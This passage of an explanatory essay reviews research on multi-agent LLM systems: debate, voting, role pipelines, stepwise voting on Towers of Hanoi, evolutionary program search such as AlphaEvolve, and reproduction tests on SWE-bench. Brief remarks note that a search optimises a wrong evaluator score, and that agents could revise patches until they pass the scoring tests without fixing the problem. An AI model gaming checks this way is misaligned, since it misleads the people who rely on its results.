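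The two questions are linked by definition, but that doesn't rule out a good filter. A filter that runs a test or looks up a source has evidence that the model lacked when it answered. Hu likewise concludes that the way to help is to add information before the revision.

When Hu had groups of agents repeatedly revise their answers, the outcome depended on whether most agents were right at the start. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups with a correct initial majority reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, compared with at most 32% for groups with a wrong initial majority. Using 24 agents instead of 6 made no difference.

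Random copying would give a smoother pattern, in which a group with 30% of its agents right at the start ends up right 30% of the time. Hu's agents followed the majority much more strongly, so their debates behaved like a vote. If that is typical, debate raises the share of right agents on easy questions and lowers it on hard ones. The average share over a benchmark could then stay flat, as it would in a martingale, even though debate changes the expected share on almost every question.

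Agents can also converge on a position that none of them started with. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), four agents managing simulated portfolios first proposed holding between 10% and 50% in cash. By the fifth round, they all proposed between 55% and 61%. Variety fell most in the first revision, and instructions to resist agreement had little effect.

### How many agents a team is worth

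The formula that Kohli used to convert nine judges into 2.2 independent ones also works for debating agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, extend it by letting the correlation between agents change with the size of the team. If the correlation among N agents is cN^(−β), then

effective agents = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

When β is 0, the correlation is the same at every team size, and the effective number of agents never exceeds 1/c. When β is between 0 and 1, the effective number grows roughly as N^β/c, so each extra agent helps less than the one before. It grows in proportion to N only if β is at least 1.

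In the tests, up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered once and then revised twice. When the agents debated, β was about 0 on all three benchmarks. The ceiling was about 1.2 effective agents on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with difficult numbers. When agents on GSM-Hard revised without seeing each other's answers, 30 agents were equivalent to about six effective agents.

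These figures measure the variety of the answers, not their accuracy, so a team whose members all answer correctly also counts as one effective agent. On one of the multiple-choice sets, the copies agreed almost completely before the debate began, so debate did not cause the low figure there. On GSM-Hard, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.78 during the debate, and more agents moved from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

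A placebo test better shows what debate adds. Instead of their peers' answers, some agents received answers to unrelated questions, similar in length and style. On GSM-Hard, their results closely followed those of agents that reviewed only their own work. Self-review added up to 18 points, and debate scored within 3 points of it, so most of the benefit came from answering again. Self-review gained far more here than in Mirzaei's tests, perhaps because the answer format required in the placebo study led to weak first attempts.

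Changing which agents communicated with each other didn't raise the ceiling. Agreement changed about as much when agents read four peers once as when they read one peer in each of four rounds. Only teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral models did better, which fits the evidence that models from different families share fewer errors.

### One agent or several at the same cost

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five multi-agent designs, giving each the same limit on reasoning tokens. They start from a theoretical argument. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that other agents produce from C. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

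I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of C would therefore make no more errors than an ideal reader of M.

The inequality is correct, but language models aren't ideal readers. Messages that add no information can still help by adding computation, as a second call to the same model can. An agent also loses no information if it gets the original question along with the messages.

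The experiments used FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks whose questions require combining several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table shows average accuracy over both benchmarks and all four models.

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.7% | 42.6% |
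| Steps in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| Subtasks in parallel | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| Different roles in parallel | 36.3% | 38.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Debate between two agents | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Several answers and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 41.1% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent had a clear lead. At 10,000 tokens, three of the five designs were within 0.6 points of it, so the paper's title is too strong for large budgets. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for the single agent and 45.5% for a single agent prompted to think longer.

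The token limits were maximums, and the systems didn't use them equally. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used under 300 reasoning tokens on average as a single agent and around 500 as a sequence of agents. The single agent still scored higher, at 33.1% compared with 28.7%. The sequence did worse partly because it failed to pass results along. On 23 questions that only the single agent got right, the right answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning but not in its final answer. The sequence also solved 72 questions that the single agent missed, so always choosing the better of their two answers would have scored 39%.

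When Tran and Kiela masked 70% of the tokens in the text that Qwen3-30B had to read, or replaced them with random ones, the model was more accurate as several agents working in sequence than as a single agent. This supports their prediction that dividing the work helps when a single agent uses its context badly. But the damage was artificial. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what happens with long documents, the single agent stayed ahead.

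In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with a single agent and with a plain vote, using 23 small models and over 5,500 runs. Debate beat the single agent by 3 to 7 points where there was room to improve, but at best tied with a vote that had the same budget for generated text. It also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. In an earlier version of the comparison, debate was 1.8 points behind, but the deficit disappeared when they fixed a fault that had silently cut off long debates. Some other negative results on debate may therefore also be too pessimistic.

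The figures for Qwen3-8B in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) are similar. On mathematics, a vote averaged 66.6% with about 24,000 tokens per problem, while a debate method called CortexDebate averaged 63.5% with 43,000. On other questions the two scored about the same, but debate again used about twice the tokens. According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, published results often mix the effect of debate with the effects of unstated design choices.

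### Role pipelines

*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B does better when it plays five roles than when it is called twice. In the five-role pipeline, the model restated the task, planned, wrote a solution, checked it and gave a final judgement. With two calls, it answered and then reviewed its answer once.

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | Tokens per GSM8K problem |
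|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 75.0% | 96.3% | 295 |
| Five roles, structured data | 45.0% | 56.0% | 8,688 |
| Five roles, plain text | 82.0% | 81.7% | 3,098 |
| Answer and review | 86.2% | 66.5% | 416 |

The format of the messages greatly affected accuracy. The pipeline at first required each role to reply in JSON, a strict data format that the small model often got wrong, so later roles had to work from broken fragments. Switching to plain text raised accuracy on GSM8K by 37 points, though the JSON version was run on fewer problems.

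The comparison is weaker evidence about review than the title suggests. The first of the two calls already scored 85.4% on GSM8K, so most of the two-call method's lead over a single call comes from the first call's prompt. The review corrected five answers out of 500 and made one correct answer wrong. On HumanEval, it corrected four programs but broke 51, because its prompt told the model always to write out a final program. Without that instruction, it corrected two and broke none. The 85.4% is the right baseline for the five-role pipeline, and even the pipeline's plain-text version scores below it.

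### The best case for several agents

Most of these experiments gave every agent the same short question, so communication could add little. The case for several agents is stronger when they know different things. If a task involves more documents than one model can read at once, and each agent reads some of them, one agent may find a crucial clause that the others haven't seen. Counting answers doesn't capture how such a team works, and Tran and Kiela's inequality assumes access to the whole context C, which no single agent here has.

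Long tasks also fill an agent's context with failed attempts and old plans. A reviewer that sees only the requirements and the finished program can't be misled by the author's reasoning. The five-role pipeline didn't test this advantage, since its checker had the same weights as the author and read everything the earlier roles had written. A fair test of code review by a second model would hide the author's reasoning from the reviewer and compare its reviews with the author's own checks, using the same number of tokens.

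Working in parallel can save time even when it doesn't improve accuracy, and comparisons of token budgets alone don't measure that saving. In Tran and Kiela's comparison, four agents limited to 2,500 tokens each scored 42.3%, and one agent limited to 10,000 scored 42.6%. If all the agents used their full allowances, the four working in parallel could finish in little more than a quarter of the single agent's time.

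The size of these advantages seems to depend on the model. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 260 configurations in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. According to Tran and Kiela, they found that at equal computation, using multiple agents mainly helped with weaker models and harder tasks. As the underlying model improved, the benefits shrank or reversed because coordination adds overhead.

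## Loops that use outside checks and keep their progress

A test suite's results do not depend on what the model that wrote the program believes. When a pipeline feeds those results back, the third premise of the argument for a ceiling fails, because the loop now has information that the model lacked. Sometimes this is only something the model would otherwise have had to work out by reasoning, such as a program's output. In other cases it is a fact that no amount of reasoning would reveal, such as how fast a program runs on a particular chip.

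Most of the successful loops with outside checks also store their progress, so the next call starts from the best work so far. Storing progress has a separate effect from the checks and can help even when the loop receives no outside information.

### What stored progress is worth

Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, regardless of what happened before. One attempt at the whole task succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. The table shows how many steps the model has to write, on average, to get all ten right, assuming the checks never make a mistake.

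| When the check runs | After a failure | Steps written on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | start again | 10,240 |
| After every step | start again | 2,046 |
| After every step | repeat only that step | 20 |

Checking every step without storing anything cuts the number of step attempts by a factor of five, because the model abandons an attempt as soon as a step is wrong. Storing the right steps cuts it by another factor of about 100. In general, if p is the chance of getting a step right, a task with n steps takes an average of n/p step attempts with storage. It takes n/p^n when each attempt runs to the end before restarting, which grows exponentially with the length of the task.

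Storing steps without checking them would not help here. The pipeline would keep wrong steps as readily as right ones, so the chance of finishing correctly would still be 1 in 1,024.

A more realistic check sometimes accepts a wrong step. If it accepts every correct step and a share f of the wrong ones, an accepted step is correct with probability 1/(1 + f) when p is 0.5. The chance that n accepted steps are all correct is therefore 1/(1 + f)^n.

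| Wrong steps accepted (f) | Ten steps all right | 100 steps all right | Steps written, with a perfect final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 20 |
| 1% | 91% | 37% | 22 |
| 5% | 61% | 0.8% | 31 |
| 20% | 16% | practically 0% | 103 |
| 100% | 0.1% | practically 0% | 10,240 |

The false-positive limit on selection applies at every step, so a check that is adequate for ten steps can be far too weak for 100. The last column shows that adding a perfect check of the finished result solves this problem for the ten-step task, because the pipeline can start over whenever a mistake gets past the step checks. Even with a step check that misses a fifth of all mistakes, this cuts the work from 10,240 steps to about 103.

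This arithmetic assumes that someone can say what a right step is. In a proof, a step can be perfectly valid and lead nowhere.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied stored progress to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Earlier work had found that leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

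Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call for every move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt. Each prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so the model can't get confused by its own earlier output.

No outside check tells MAKER whether a move is right. It samples answers to the same step until one of them has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors are the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

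p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

and all s steps are right with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For the 20-disk puzzle this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Step accuracy 99% | Step accuracy 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | almost 100% |

The lead in votes, k, that a pipeline needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows as s ln s. With a step accuracy of 99% and k = 4, the system needs about four answers per step. Four separate attempts at the whole puzzle would cost about the same but would almost certainly all fail.

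This works only with a vote at every step. If each call makes m moves, two answers agree only when all m moves match, and the compute required rises by a factor of 1/p^(m − 1), where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, that factor is 2.7 for blocks of 100 moves and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000.

The group ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and k = 3. It made no errors. The first three votes settled most steps, but one step took 18 rounds.

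The formula assumes that errors are independent, but some of the model's errors were correlated. When the group allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected by chance. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, since both are signs that the run has gone wrong. This barely changed the average accuracy but removed some of the repeated mistakes, which can win a vote.

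Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution that no single agent could have produced. Their claim is defensible by the definitions used so far. At 99.9% accuracy per move, an attempt without voting succeeds less than once in 10^455 tries, so the whole puzzle is a blind spot for single runs. The pipeline solves it without any outside information about the moves. The strict argument for a ceiling fails here because a pipeline that picks from a pool at each step can assemble an answer that would never appear in a pool of complete answers.

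But the model could already do every part of the task almost perfectly, and the researchers put the strategy in the prompt (one that models often suggest themselves) and decided what counted as a step. A short program also solves the puzzle, as they acknowledge, so a model allowed to write and run code doesn't need a million calls. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a known plan, separately from whether it can find one.

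The method suits tasks that someone can divide into small steps in advance. Everything that matters for the next step has to fit into a short description, and each step has to meet the usual two conditions for voting. Processing a long list of standard forms might qualify. Research mostly doesn't, because nobody knows the steps beforehand.

### Searching with an exact evaluator

If an outside evaluator can score any finished candidate, nobody needs to know the right steps. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses such an evaluator. People write most of a program and leave one function open. A language model proposes versions of that function, the evaluator runs each one and scores the result, and the better versions go into later prompts for the model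 to improve on.

One of their problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions in each dimension, such that no three of the points lie on a line. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. Checking such a set is easy, so it didn't matter how many of the model's other proposals were nonsense.

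Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a more general successor, also from Google DeepMind. FunSearch needed millions of samples and changed 10 to 20 lines of code, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can change hundreds. A user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and code that scores any version of it. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It draws a program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
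2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a model for changes.
3. It applies the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
4. It stores the program and its score in the database.

The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which makes fewer but better proposals.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers. Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied repeatedly, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve found the new method indirectly, through 15 successive improvements to a program that searches for such methods.

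Those 15 changes show why storage matters. Suppose one call in 100 finds the next useful change. A single call would then make all 15 with probability 10^−30, but a loop that stores each one needs 1,500 calls on average. In practice, a change may help only in combination with a later one, and its score won't rise before then. The database therefore also keeps varied programs that aren't among the best. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind. In its experiments, always building on the best program gave quick gains and then stalled, while a weighted choice among many programs kept producing improvements.

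Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Some of the improvements are tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that all of them touch a central one, and the previous record was 592.

The system also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The evaluator was a simulator of the data centres that used records of past workloads. Measurements after Google put the rule into use confirmed the simulator's results, and the rule recovers on average 0.7% of the data centres' computing capacity. The system also improved an operation used in training Gemini. The evaluator timed each candidate on real chips, and the best one sped up the operation by 23% on average, which cut the total training time by 1%.

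A search like this optimises whatever score the evaluator gives, even where that score is wrong. In the matrix problem, a method with even a small numerical error isn't a solution, so the evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number before checking the method. For the job-assignment rule, Novikov's group tested the final version on recent data that the search hadn't used. They say the main limitation of the approach is that it needs an automatic evaluator, which excludes work that depends on experiments done by hand.

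### Sampling without selection

Novikov and colleagues tested the value of stored progress by giving the model the same starting program every time. They kept the evaluator, so this version is repeated sampling with a perfect selector. It did worse than the full system at the same computing budget on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and the touching spheres. They show each result as a curve averaged over three runs and do not give the numerical values.

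An independent comparison is much less favourable to elaborate loops. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The first method draws independent programs from the model and returns the best. The second draws a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without crashing, and asks for a new batch, over a few generations. It keeps some progress but doesn't use scores until the end. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same information about the problem and a budget of $20.

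Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in generations did so on six. Both counts include two problems on which all three methods tied. The table shows five of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | Better | Independent | In generations | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching spheres, 11 dimensions | higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
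| Packing circles in a square | higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

The group ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a single win or loss means little. The overall pattern still suggests that clever selection does not produce most of the gain. AlphaEvolve's large lead on the spheres might show what a longer search adds, but AlphaEvolve also had more expert advice and an unknown, probably much larger, budget.

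The formulation of the problem mattered more than the search. On the uncertainty inequality, all three methods improved the previous record only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482 with the same budget. Hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice, but in only one of three with a plain description of the task.

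In another experiment, they used search methods to design pipelines of model calls for competition mathematics. The evaluator was noisy because it scored each candidate pipeline on only three passes through the problems. The pipelines with the highest scores did worse on new problems than a plain majority vote. A high score over three passes is partly luck, so a search that keeps the highest scorer among many candidates tends to select one that got lucky.

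### Giving the model a test

In software, the most useful outside check is usually a test that fails on the faulty code and passes after the fix. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a reproduction test helps in *ORACLE-SWE*. On 1,243 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, they gave an agent one piece of correct information at a time, extracted from the official solution or the benchmark's tests. In every condition the agent could explore the code, run tests and revise its work, so even the baseline was a loop with some outside feedback.

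| Information supplied | Bug fixes | New features | Restructuring code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Tests of existing behaviour | 29.2% | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| Places to edit | 37.1% | 21.6% | 39.0% |
| Functions to use | 37.7% | 21.2% | 50.0% |
| Code involved in the failure | 39.8% | 22.6% | 40.9% |
| Reproduction test | 67.3% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

The reproduction test raised success by 42 to 46 points, far more than anything else. With all five pieces of information, success reached at least 97% for every combination of model and benchmark the group tested. Most baseline failures therefore didn't come from an inability to write the code.

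One objection is that the supplied tests are the ones the benchmark uses for scoring, so the agent could revise its answer until it passed them. Li and colleagues looked for patches that passed the tests without solving the problem and found none, but they read only 50 themselves and left the rest to GPT-5. They also replaced the test code with a plain-language summary of what the software should do, and the gain shrank by only 4%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning what the task required, since the original descriptions are often vague. Agents also ran fewer test commands with the reproduction test, about 5 per task compared with 11 or 12 without it, which supports the same explanation.

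In practice, the agent doesn't have the official tests, so the group also had a model write them. For 100 tasks from each benchmark, a stronger model wrote the test and a weaker one used it to solve the task.

| Benchmark | Writes the test | Solves the task | Gain over the solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 26 points |
| SWE-bench Live | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | 24 points |
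| SWE-bench Pro, Python | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | 28 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, Go | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | 19 points |

These pairs even did better than the stronger model alone, which is evidence that dividing the work helped. But when the weaker model did both jobs, the gain was at most 4 points. Running code is an outside check, but the model still determines what the code should do, and a test based on its misunderstanding will confirm that misunderstanding. Only 20.5% of the tests that agents wrote fully reproduced the problem, and over half missed some cases.

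### Scores of whole systems

The software that controls what a model sees, which actions it can take and how it recovers from errors is often called a harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. It cites SWE-agent, the system that Li's group used, as the first demonstration that a better interface can substantially raise a model's SWE-bench score without changing the model. A published SWE-bench score therefore always depends on both the model and its harness, and swapping the harnesses of two models can reverse their ranking.

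Pipelines have also held records on hard benchmarks. In February 2026 a system by Johan Land scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The examples provide an outside check, since a pipeline can write a program for a suspected rule and test whether it reproduces them. According to Gideoni and colleagues, many of the best methods for such puzzles generate a large number of programs and pick one. In May 2026 Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% on the original problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics questions.

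Later single models beat both scores, although the second comparison isn't strict because the later result used a corrected set of problems. The records suggest that a pipeline's lead over single models can be short-lived, but they don't measure what the pipelines added. Measuring that would require single runs of the same models on the same problems and, ideally, a plain vote using the same amount of compute.

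### Who deserves the credit

In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that FunSearch had made "the first discoveries in open problems in mathematical sciences using LLMs". The word "using" doesn't specify how much the model contributed. One way to find out is to change one part of a system at a time and see how the result changes.

Newer systems such as AlphaEvolve do better with stronger models, and AlphaEvolve's results on matrix multiplication got worse when it used only a small one. FunSearch, an earlier system, gained nothing from larger models. Its model mainly supplied plausible variations of programs, and the evaluator scored them. Even so, the model replaced the rules for changing programs that people wrote by hand in older evolutionary methods.

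The evaluator is necessary, but it can only test the programs the model proposes, so the model must have a reasonable chance of proposing a useful change. A loop with an evaluator can combine many small successes into a result that no single run would reach, but it stalls if the model is very unlikely to propose the next improvement.

The comparison by Gideoni and colleagues suggests that the people who set up a search deserve more credit than they usually get. Replacing the search method often changed little, while a better formulation of the problem beat every search that used the old one. Novikov's group acknowledges that the mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to state them. For some matrix sizes, the researchers also got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

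The division of labour can change, though. In systems like AlphaEvolve, the model only proposes candidates within a search that people designed, as *AgentDiscover* (2026) points out. *AgentDiscover* puts the agent in charge of the search and leaves only the scoring to an outside program. If a model can also choose a good formulation of the problem, it takes over much of the work that people did.

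Whether the result counts as the model's own capability depends partly on what one counts as part of a run. A mathematician who uses a computer still gets credit for the theorem, and most people would accept that a model can do more with a compiler than without one. Many scores that developers report as single runs already include such help. On SWE-bench, one attempt is a whole session of editing and testing, and the agents that proved Erdős's conjectures could revise their proofs with a proof checker. People credit the score to a pipeline if an outer program starts the next attempt and passes on the best result so far, but to the model if it does the same within one long session, though the computation may be nearly identical.

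Whether a gain belongs to the model or to the whole loop matters for predicting what the model will do without its evaluator. A model that finds a better matrix method in thousands of scored attempts may be unable to pick the better of two untested ideas. Novikov and colleagues propose training the next generation of models on what AlphaEvolve finds. If that works, later models could reach in one run results that now require the whole loop, and the gain would then belong to the model by any definition.
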